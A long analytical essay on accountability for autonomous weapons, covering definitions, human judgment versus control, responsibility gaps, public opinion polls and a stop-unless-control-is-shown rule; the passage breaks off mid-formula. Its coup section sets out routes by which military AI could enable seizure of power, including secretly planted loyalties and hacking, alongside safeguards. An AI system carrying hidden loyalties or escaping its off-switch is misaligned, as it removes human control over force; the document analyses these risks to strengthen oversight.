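# Accountability for killer robots: democratic oversight of military AI and proof of control

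## What autonomous weapons are and what accountability means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensors and software to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", though most are missiles, guns or small drones. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Some use artificial intelligence, while others follow simple rules and have been in service for decades.

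Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to two more years of talks but made no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). For now, checking autonomous weapons projects falls mostly to each country's own institutions. How well they can do this depends partly on how their rules define autonomous weapons, because a rule applies only to the systems its definition covers.

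### One tank, three systems

Suppose an enemy tank stands at the edge of a village.

An army's decision-support system searches drone video, satellite pictures and radio intercepts for likely targets. It flags a tank and ranks it above other finds. An officer looks at the evidence, agrees that it is a tank, weighs the danger to nearby villagers and orders an artillery strike. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapon systems, covers only weapon systems, so it seems not to apply to software like this, which does not fire anything itself.

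With a semi-autonomous weapon system, an operator might see a tank on a screen, mark it and launch a missile. The missile may then, on its own, track the tank, time its final dive and home in after the radio link fails. The system is still semi-autonomous because a person picked that particular tank. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the operator must have selected either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. A type of target does not count as a group, even one as narrow as a single model of tank.

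Now suppose the operator launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on, and tells it to attack any tank of that model within ten square kilometres during the next hour. It finds the tank by the village and destroys it. The operator chose the model, the area and the hour, but nobody chose this particular tank or looked at the village in the minute before the strike. That makes the munition an autonomous weapon system. For Article 36 (2024), a British advocacy group, the key feature is that sensor processing, not the user, determines exactly what the weapon strikes, when and where.

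Delegates at the Geneva talks have drawn nearly the same line. Their group of governmental experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Another United Nations transcript records him explaining, before the adoption, how delegates should read the characterization of these weapons. He said that a formation the attackers have themselves identified is a specific group of targets, but that a system still falls under the characterization if the attackers set only a category and the system determines which objects within it to engage.

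The one real difference is whether intent matters. US policy counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only what an operator has selected. The Geneva chair insisted that only capability matters, whatever the designers intended. The Pentagon treats a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fires the same missile down a road where nobody has spotted anything, no person has picked the target. An inspector who examined only the missile could not tell whether it was semi-autonomous, because that depends on the crew's procedures.

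### The disputed meaning of autonomy

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find that the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share a "standard view", on which a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without human input at the time. Other, "demanding" views reserve the word for more sophisticated weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but this slightly overstates the disagreement.

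In the best-known example, Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2017 described autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Hardly any machine of 2017 could have met that description, so the promise committed Britain to very little. The ministry has since softened the definition. A more elaborate definition, which Lundgren and Wood take from the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, requires a system that can change its own internal states and perhaps its own rules. Lundgren and Wood object that such a weapon could never pass the tests that the law of war demands, so this definition makes every autonomous weapon unlawful from the start.

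The standard view, by contrast, is too broad. It includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals and even landmines, which the Pentagon's directive has to exclude by name. The word "lethal", used in the Geneva talks, does not narrow the definition much. The experts' characterization covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, and Lundgren and Wood point out that an interceptor qualifies if its debris can fall on a town. They would keep the broad definition as a base and add terms for each purpose.

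A broad definition is safer for oversight because a legislature can exempt missile interceptors after reviewing them, but it may never review a system that the definition misses. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) similarly object that definitions that depend on "full autonomy" or superhuman learning leave out most of the systems that armies already use.

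### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists often sort weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes between activation and strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to human-supervised ones and "out of the loop" to full autonomy.

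The match is imperfect, because the directive counts an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous if it can fire without further input. US policy thus treats a ship's gun that shoots down missiles as autonomous even when a sailor stands ready to switch it off, though a news report might well reassure readers that a human is "on the loop". How much that should reassure them depends on how many seconds the sailor has to intervene.

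The labels also describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point to loitering munitions that can switch between strikes that a human authorises and strikes that the AI executes, depending on the mission. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise such a weapon as having a human in the loop.

The 2023 version of the directive dropped "human" from the phrase "human operator". The change has caused more alarm than it should, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

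### Judgment and control

Two standards for the human role compete in official debate, and people often take one for the other.

The American standard requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon, according to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, according to a second note by the Congressional Research Service (2026). All the judgment may therefore come before launch. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion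 Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS of the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

Many states and campaigners want meaningful human control, which means that a person has the information, time and power to decide on an attack or stop it.

The two standards differ sharply when applied to the loitering munition. A commander who has studied the ten square kilometres, believes the villagers have left and trusts a well-tested weapon may have exercised appropriate judgment, even if nobody can recall the drone. Meaningful human control is much harder to establish, because by the time of the strike the commander's information may be an hour old and no one can stop the attack. A ten-minute flight over empty desert would come closer to meaningful control. A weapon that keeps a human in the loop can also fail this stricter standard if the operator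 has two seconds to approve each target and sees only a dot on a map.

Diplomats have argued over these words for years. In March 2026 several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy. The US delegation reportedly opposed "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care". The September report affirmed that compliance with the law needs both control and judgment, which Human Rights Watch (2026) counted as a gain. But the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had defended those requirements as part of putting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice. States agreed on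 the word "control" but reserved their own views of what it required. Before the adoption, Turkey put on record that it understood the word to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control.

### What is in use in 2026

Autonomous weapons are best documented in air defence. Guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, and missile systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, can identify and engage incoming missiles or rockets faster than a crew could aim. Nobody seriously disputes that they have autonomous modes. They are also the least controversial autonomous weapons, because they mostly shoot at objects rather than people. An early attack weapon, the Harpy, is nearly as well documented. Israel deployed this loitering munition, which seeks out radars, in the late 1980s.

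Attack drones are harder to classify. Jamming has given armies a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack after losing their radio link. Such a drone is semi-autonomous if the operator had already marked the target, and autonomous if it goes on to search for a target by itself. Film of the explosion will rarely show which happened. Using public data from 2019 to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet, Ukraine's Saker Scout and Turkey's Kargu as deployed, and say that the Lancet "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. "Deployed" here means that the drone is in the field, which does not establish that anyone has used it with the autonomous functions switched on. WFTV reported in November 2026 that activists believe drones have struck targets independently in a few instances but that no widespread rollout has followed. Claims about particular attacks, including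 one from Ukraine's defence industry that drones killed soldiers with no human oversight, remain unproven.

Militaries use software that recommends targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender as deployed. It is unclear how long officers look at each recommendation or how often anyone rejects one. Anews observed that public information often does not establish how much humans were involved in a given attack.

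The Congressional Research Service says that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports, and that senior defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing lethal ones.

### Four questions about accountability

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. For any military project, this means asking who must answer, to whom, for what, and with what consequences.

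All four questions need an answer. A defence ministry that publishes its test results is open, but it is not accountable if nobody can cut its budget or stop the project. The developer, meaning the company or laboratory that builds the system, answers to the ministry, but the ministry is also its customer and may want the weapon as badly as the developer wants the contract. Oversight becomes democratic when the ministry in turn answers to the legislature and, through elected representatives, to the public.

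The questions of accountability also change over time. Before a weapon exists, they concern plans and designs. Before it is used, they concern evidence and orders, and they involve the commander who decides to deploy the weapon and the operator who activates or supervises it. After harm, they concern what each of these people knew and did.

| Stage | Who answers | To whom | For what | With what consequence |
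|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a weapon is built | Developer; officials who sponsor the project | Defence ministry; legislature | The purpose of the weapon and the plan for controlling it | Loss of approval or money |
| Before it is used | Developer; ministry's testers and lawyers; commander | Ministry's leaders; legislature | Test results, lawfulness, training, limits on targets, area and time | Delay, restriction or withdrawal |
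| After harm | Operator; commander; ministry; developer | Courts; legislature; the public, including victims' families | What they knew, decided and failed to prevent | Punishment, dismissal, compensation or cancellation |

The last row depends heavily on the first. Investigators can reconstruct an attack only from what the system recorded, and engineers decide what it records during design. The Geneva report offers little help at that stage because, according to Human Rights Watch, references to design and development were also removed from the final text. That leaves national institutions to ask about design and development.

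The second column lists no machines, because diplomats and campaigners agree that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to them. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the March draft's recognition of this principle. It also argued that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control. The Pentagon holds that commanders and operators can be responsible for a weapon they do not control moment by moment, so long as they used it with appropriate care.

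The dispute over words reflects two positions on what governments should do. One is that no project should go ahead until its developers have proved to the public that people can keep the weapon under control. The other is that a country should build these weapons fast because its rivals will. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior US officials have said competitors may compel the United States to develop them. When the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he complained that war was changing faster than the process meant to support it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

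## The argument that military AI projects should answer to the public

People who want military AI projects to answer to the public give four independent reasons. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, there may be nobody to fairly blame. Leaders may go to war more readily if none of their own soldiers are at risk. An army that needs few people to run it could serve the interests of a small group. And citizens should have a say in these weapons because they pay for them and live with the dangers.

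### Who is to blame when a machine chooses

The manufacturer or operator of a machine traditionally answers for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines break this rule, because neither can predict what such a machine will do and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not predict. Society must therefore either give up these machines, an option he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly answer for the harm a machine causes.

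Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war and drew a stronger conclusion:

1. A war is just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, civilian deaths above all.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon does what would be a war crime if a human did it, nobody can justly answer for it.
3. It is therefore wrong to send such weapons to war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that a dead soldier's family is entitled to know who decided to kill him and why. For the second premise, he imagines an aircraft controlled by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and the AI has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they do not justify it. Sparrow asks who should stand trial and rules out each candidate in turn.

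The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns will also make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow accepts that a commander can be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, convicting the commander would mean punishing someone for a decision they did not make.

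That leaves the machine, but punishing it makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then be no better than sending a human soldier, and the army would lose its reason for building it.

This argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so the argument probably doesn't apply to a loitering munition that targets one model of tank. He granted that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected faster combat and attacks on radio links to lead armies to drop the requirement. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he later defended part of the ethical case for autonomous targeting.

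Defenders of command responsibility reject the second premise. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), the commander controls the one decision that matters, whether to activate the weapon. Anyone who activates a weapon knowing that it will act by itself can foresee that it may make mistakes. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility in the whole military chain of command. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" to keep people morally and legally responsible, and warns that a soldier can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure in a system too complex for anyone in that position to follow.

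These replies show that someone can be to blame, but not when. Any weapon can go wrong, so a commander who foresees an error is not automatically reckless. The commander is reckless only if the risk was too high, and someone must already have decided how much risk is acceptable.

### A tolerable rate of wrongful deaths

Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that whoever gives a weapon to someone unfit to use it is responsible for the result. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to answer for themselves. He concluded that no one could fairly be held responsible for what such weapons do. Simpson and Müller think the comparison shows the opposite. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda, is plainly responsible for the killings those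 children carried out.

They then ask how responsibility works for a bridge. The engineer must build it to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder and probably the inspector are to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps away a sound bridge, it may be nobody's fault.

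Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". For an autonomous weapon, it would state how reliably the weapon must attack only combatants. Suppose the tolerance level allowed one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. Engineers would be to blame if bad design made their weapon do worse, and so would commanders who used it outside its approved conditions. If everyone kept to the standard, nobody would be to blame for the remaining deaths, although somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a known side effect.

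So an accountability gap remains, but a government has chosen how large it is. That choice must leave non-combatants on the other side at a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows.

A fall in total deaths would not be enough to make autonomous weapons acceptable, as an example from the philosopher James Lenman shows. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 deaths. Another leaves 11 by making 19 million people almost perfectly safe while raising the risk for the other million to 1 in 100,000. The second policy saves more lives, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of everyone else. Autonomous weapons would be objectionable in the same way if they protected an army's soldiers by endangering foreign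 villagers. Simpson and Müller would accept them if the villagers became safer too, even if the soldiers gained much more.

Neither the developer nor the army is a good choice to set the rate, because a looser standard saves the developer money and lets the army protect its own troops at the expense of people it does not answer to. Simpson and Müller argue that public authorities should set it, should license a weapon only after thorough testing and inspection, and are to blame if they fail to regulate. They add that if an engineer innocently meets a legal standard that was too lax, the public may be morally responsible. If citizens share the blame for a bad standard, they have a strong claim to know what it is.

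They also need to know whether weapons meet it, which no single incident can show. One dead farmer does not prove that a weapon exceeds its permitted rate, just as one patient's hallucinations do not prove that a malaria drug is unsafe. Overseers would need records of many attacks. They would also need an honest estimate of how often human soldiers kill the wrong people in similar situations, because the first condition compares the weapon's rate with theirs.

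The hardest problem with this reply is that voters in one country would be setting the risk for villagers in another, and they might be too willing to risk other people's lives. Simpson and Müller require a standard that each person at risk could reasonably accept, but the villagers have no vote to enforce it. Public oversight can therefore put someone in charge of setting the level of risk without ensuring that it is fair.

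The dispute began as a case for prohibition but ends up supporting regulation. Sparrow's argument is weak when applied to the weapons armies have now, but the best answer to it depends on a public authority that sets a standard, tests weapons against it and takes the blame if the standard is bad. A government that sets no such standard is not justified in using this answer to defend its weapons.

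### War without soldiers at risk

Leaders who need votes may hesitate to start a war that will kill many of their own soldiers, because voters dislike such losses. Weapons that keep soldiers out of danger weaken this restraint. If nothing replaces it, leaders will use force more readily, so legislatures and voters need another way to check the decision to go to war. Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons, call this a serious objection to them.

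Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested the premise about voters in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a study of remotely piloted drones funded by the US Army War College. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market. Each participant read one of 12 mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen, with roughly 300 people per story. The stories differed in whether the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. They also differed in whether its purpose was to fight terrorists, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killing or save a foreign government from violent overthrow.

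Participants who read about drones expected the fewest American casualties, and they supported the attack more than those who read about ground troops, regardless of the attack's purpose. But the effect was small. On a four-point scale, average support under every condition stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove". Drones changed support about as much as gender did, and no more than party loyalty did. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

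Even that small effect may have little to do with soldiers' safety. People who read that the president is sending drones may guess other things about the war, such as that the place is too dangerous for troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three more experiments, in which participants learned that the weather had dictated the choice between drones and ground troops. Support no longer differed between the two. The paper in effect corrects the original study, which Walsh had also worked on.

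The correction weakens the argument but does not refute it. Weather does not usually determine which weapons a president uses, so if people infer something reassuring from the choice of drones, a president who chooses them may still gain support. The experiments also measured reactions to an attack that had not yet happened. Fear of casualties may matter most in the second or third year of a war, after losses have mounted, and a mock news story cannot reproduce those conditions.

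Walsh and Schulzke point out that making a drone autonomous cannot make its pilot any safer, because the pilot already sits far from the battlefield. That is true of aircraft, but on the ground, autonomous machines might replace infantry where remote control is impractical. This could remove the political risk of losing ground troops, which drones leave in place. However, a government that loses a machine has less to avenge than one that loses a pilot, which might keep some crises from growing.

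The experiments support demanding that legislators debate an attack by machines as seriously as they would debate sending troops, but they don't justify the stronger claim that autonomous weapons will make democracies much more warlike.

### Force that needs few people

A coup needs the help of many people, including soldiers, and in mature democracies soldiers rarely agree to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that machines able to replace soldiers would remove this protection. A leader with fully autonomous forces would not need many people's help to seize power. So no single person should control such forces, and people outside the chain of command must be able to check who controls them.

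A small force can carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. These forces were enough because the rest of the army did not intervene. The researchers describe four ways someone could use military AI to take power, and propose safeguards for each.

| Route to a coup | How it would work | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
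| Loyalty to one leader | The military builds systems that obey one person, such as the head of state | Train systems to refuse illegal orders; divide command among many officers, or require several people to approve orders to large groups |
| Hidden loyalty | A developer secretly makes systems loyal to someone outside the chain of command | Buy from several suppliers that use different developers' AI; install a hard-coded off-switch under human control |
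| Hacking | Someone with far better cyber skills disables or captures many systems at once | Use the best defensive tools to secure military systems, developers and overseers |
| Secret build-up | An official or company uses automated research and factories to make a private force | Put military research, and factories that could switch to weapons, under executive and legislative oversight |

They also want many independent groups to test these systems in a wide range of scenarios before any army deploys them. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

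The obvious objection is that the argument is speculative, and it does fail as a description of the weapons now in service. Even a large stock of loitering munitions could not arrest a cabinet or hold a television station for a week. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI much more advanced than any that then existed, and all but the last route also require an army to have already deployed fully autonomous systems.

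The argument is stronger as advice about design. Whoever specifies a weapon decides whose orders it obeys, how many people must agree and who can switch it off. These choices become harder to change once thousands of the weapons are in service, so a legislature that waited for evidence of a coup would act too late. Some precautions, such as buying from several suppliers and sending large orders through several officers, would make sense even if nobody ever planned a coup.

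Other proposals are difficult. A weapon that refuses illegal orders has to judge what is legal, but armies now design their systems to follow instructions and leave legality to human operators. Davidson and colleagues admit that people may not trust machines with such judgments, and that a plotter might find a legal loophole that a soldier would reject. An off-switch protects the public only if the plotter does not control it. Dividing command looks like the soundest proposal because senior officers would still need the cooperation of junior ones, a check that already works. But it gives up some of the speed and savings in manpower that make these weapons attractive.

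### Consent and the polls

People who pay for something dangerous and bear its risks are entitled to a say in whether and how others build it. Citizens pay for autonomous weapons through their taxes and bear the risks of malfunctions, retaliation, and wars that the weapons make easier to start. These projects therefore need citizens' consent, given through elected representatives.

Citizens can consent to military AI projects by electing the people who vote on the defence budget, but only if the budget shows what the money buys. American voters can hardly have agreed to lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have not publicly confirmed exist.

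Several polls have asked Americans what they would accept. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a survey commissioned by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Morning Consult also ran Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which surveyed 2,200 adults between 6 and 8 March. Fox News polled voters during the fifth week of the 2026 conflict with Iran. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) covers a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit.

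| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF, February 2026 | Whether a human should "always make the final decision" before any use of lethal force | 79% said yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 2026 | Whether to require a human operator's approval before an AI-powered military system can take a life | About 72% in favour, 13% against, 15% not sure |
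| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 2026 | Whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill in war | 29% agreed, 57% disagreed, 14% not sure |
| Fox News, 2026 | Whether a human must make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, or AI alone should | 93% human, 7% AI alone |
| Gallup, reported by Axios, 2025 | Whether they support developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts | 39% in favour, 48% against |

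The gap between 57% and 93% is probably due more to the wording of the questions than to people changing their minds. Fox News asked people to choose between a human and AI alone, and its two answers add up to 100%. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked a yes-or-no question but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In that poll, 29% agreed that AI weapons could decide to kill, but only 13% opposed requiring human approval, so some people probably misread the question.

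The poll's sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that also had an interest in the result. It cited the poll when it published *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*, which announced a letter asking Congress to have a person approve every target. The 75% figure it cited came from a question about whether decisions to use lethal force should "involve meaningful human judgment" or be left entirely to AI, which gave people little reason to reject human judgment.

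Still, large majorities in these polls want a person to make the final decision to kill, regardless of who paid for the poll. US Defense Department policy does not guarantee this, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," and people can exercise all of that judgment before launch.

Opinion outside the United States is similar but milder. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries including China, Germany and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Only one involved fully autonomous killing, a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

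That use came last in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain (3.89). Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people do not reject military AI as such but are mainly uneasy about lethal force without human oversight. They also note that their example was defensive, and that an attacking weapon would probably have met more principled opposition.

Public consent may also depend on what rival countries do. Axios reports that Americans' views changed when they were asked to suppose that another country was working on AI weapons. A government that consulted its citizens might therefore get permission to build such weapons, so the argument from consent does not guarantee that citizens will always refuse.

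### Ignorance, secrecy and civilian control

A general might object that voters know nothing about weapons, and polls give this objection some support. About four in ten voters told Fox News that they were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons systems, while 93% wanted a human to make the final decision. At least roughly three in ten must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile. Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was whether people thought AI in general was good for society. This held even for the fully autonomous system, where that belief was about four times as strong a predictor as moral opposition to machines that kill.

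The public can hold military AI projects accountable without being polled on whether to approve a targeting system, which would be a poor way to decide. Voters elect the people who appoint bridge inspectors, and they can complain if a bridge collapses, but they do not inspect the concrete themselves. With military AI, voters should decide the questions about values: what the weapon is for, how many wrongful deaths are tolerable, and who must be able to stop it.

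Some evidence suggests that people can handle such questions. In the survey experiment behind *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), people's judgments of a strike depended on the combination of how a country used drones and what limits it observed. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, found Americans receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI at home and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

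A stronger objection is that public oversight could expose military secrets. If an enemy learns which camouflage fools a weapon's sensors or which frequency jams its radio, soldiers may die. No sensible oversight scheme would publish such details. But the need for secrecy justifies hiding a weapon's technical details much more than the rules that govern it. Disclosing who approves autonomous weapons, what standard they must meet and who can halt a project need not tell an enemy how to defeat the weapons. The case for keeping test results secret falls between these two, and legislators can examine the results in private.

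Secrecy could also help someone build a private army, which is hard to hide today because so many people have to take part. A project that used AI to cut its staff to a trusted few could easily keep secrets from parliament as well as from the enemy. Davidson and colleagues want enough people to work on military research for whistleblowers to notice a plot and raise the alarm.

The last objection is that democracies already control their armed forces, since generals obey elected civilians. This principle has prevented a great deal of harm, but it deals mainly with disobedient generals, and two of the four arguments are about the elected leader. A president who can fight without casualties has less reason for restraint, and Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup. As formal head of the military, a president would even have a respectable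 reason to ask for machines that obey the president, and their more perfect obedience would increase the danger.

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that governments, armed forces and technology companies cannot be left to regulate military AI by themselves, so civil society must take part. They do not explain what power civil society should have. Campaigners and academics can expose a bad project, but they are unelected and cannot cut its budget.

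A legislature is part of civilian control and can cut the budget, so the objection that civilian control is enough holds wherever legislators know what the military is building, understand the standard it must meet and are prepared to stop a project that fails. Otherwise, civilian control amounts to trusting the executive that ordered the weapon.

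## A rule that stops a project unless control is shown

Legislators who are prepared to stop a bad project will still face doubtful cases, where developers cannot prove that people can control the weapon and critics cannot prove that they can't. A rule that stops a project unless its developers show that the system is under control would decide these cases in advance. It would put the burden of proof on the people who want the weapon.

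### What critics have asked for

Hardly anyone has explicitly asked for this rule. Most critics of autonomous weapons want a ban, regulation or a mix of the two.

Stop Killer Robots' *Military and killer robots* calls for new international law with bans and regulations, but does not seek to ban weapons under meaningful human control. In an open letter on the same page, John MacBride, a retired lieutenant-colonel, asks for a ban on developing killer robots as well as using them. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but not on all military AI, which could do good by, for example, improving the detection of surprise attacks. Project Ploughshares' *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry* argues for binding agreements against weapons that are not under human control. The Women's International League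 for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) went furthest, telling the United Nations in 2025 that it opposed all military use of AI and that governance would not be enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues ask for regulation, with oversight based on a system's technical behavior rather than its makers' intentions.

Under a ban on weapons outside human control, somebody still has to decide which weapons those are. If a ministry insists that its new drone is under control and campaigners doubt it, one side has to prove its case, and most of these demands don't specify which. The burden-of-proof rule requires the ministry to prove it, so a government could adopt the rule with or without a ban.

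The closest proposal to this rule in public debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The ban would not cover a drone that searches for one model of tank, because such a drone is not superintelligent. In the US Congress, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would put the Pentagon's own review of autonomous weapons into law.

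### Five choices inside the rule

The requirement to "show that it is under control" leaves many details undecided. The table applies the rule to the loitering munition that targets one model of tank.

| Choice | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must show | An operator can switch the drone off while the radio link works | The drone stays in its area, attacks only that model and stops after an hour, even under jamming |
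| How convincing the evidence must be | Control is more likely than not | Control meets a stated probability, in conditions that the judge has chosen |
| Who judges it | The office that ordered the drone | Testers outside that office, who report to the legislature |
| When it is due | Before mass production | Before full development, before soldiers receive the drone and after major software changes |
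| What follows from failure | The ministry writes a report and carries on | Money stops until the developers succeed |

One loose choice can make four strict ones ineffective. For example, if the office that ordered the drone also judges the evidence, the drone can meet a 99% standard as long as someone in that office is willing to write down "99%".

Nobody can demonstrate control of a weapon that does not exist yet, so a government that demanded proof before any research would in effect ban the weapon. A workable rule would have to require more at each stage: a credible plan at the start, results from a prototype on a closed range before full development, and realistic trials before fielding.

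Stopping a project can mean cancelling it or suspending it. Cancellation breaks up the engineering team, while suspension lets the team come back with better evidence. Suspension seems fairer when the trials were poor but the weapon itself may be sound. However, a suspended project keeps its supporters, who may use the time to lobby for an exemption.

### How the default decides doubtful cases

Suppose an authority overrides its default decision only when it is at least 90% sure. If projects stop by default, developers must persuade it that the weapon is at least 90% likely to be controllable. If projects continue by default, critics must persuade it that the weapon is at least 90% likely to be uncontrollable. A weapon with a 60% chance of being controllable would be stopped under the first default and go ahead under the second, on the same evidence. The default determines the outcome whenever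 the chance of control is between 10% and 90%, and new weapons with little test data will often fall in that range.

The default also affects how much evidence there is, because developers run most of the trials and keep the logs. If their project continues unless somebody proves it dangerous, they have little reason to hold a trial that might go badly. A rule that stops the project unless they prove control gives them a reason to produce evidence. This is probably the best argument for the rule, and it holds even if the required probability is modest. However, developers who need a good result will choose easy trials if allowed, so the judge has to choose the conditions.

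A stop-by-default rule will also block some weapons that would have worked well. These mistakes are hard to see because nobody can identify the soldiers whom a cancelled interceptor would have saved. How many such mistakes to accept depends on how much harm they do compared with the harm from fielding weapons that people can't control.

### Working out the threshold

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let p be the probability that the system is controllable. If the government approves the system, the country gains B if it is controllable and loses L if it is not. If the government refuses, the country loses C by going without the system.

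Approval is then worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and refusal is worth −C. Approval is the better choice when

pB − (1 − p)L > −C.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + L) > L − C, and so

**p > (L − C) / (B + L).**

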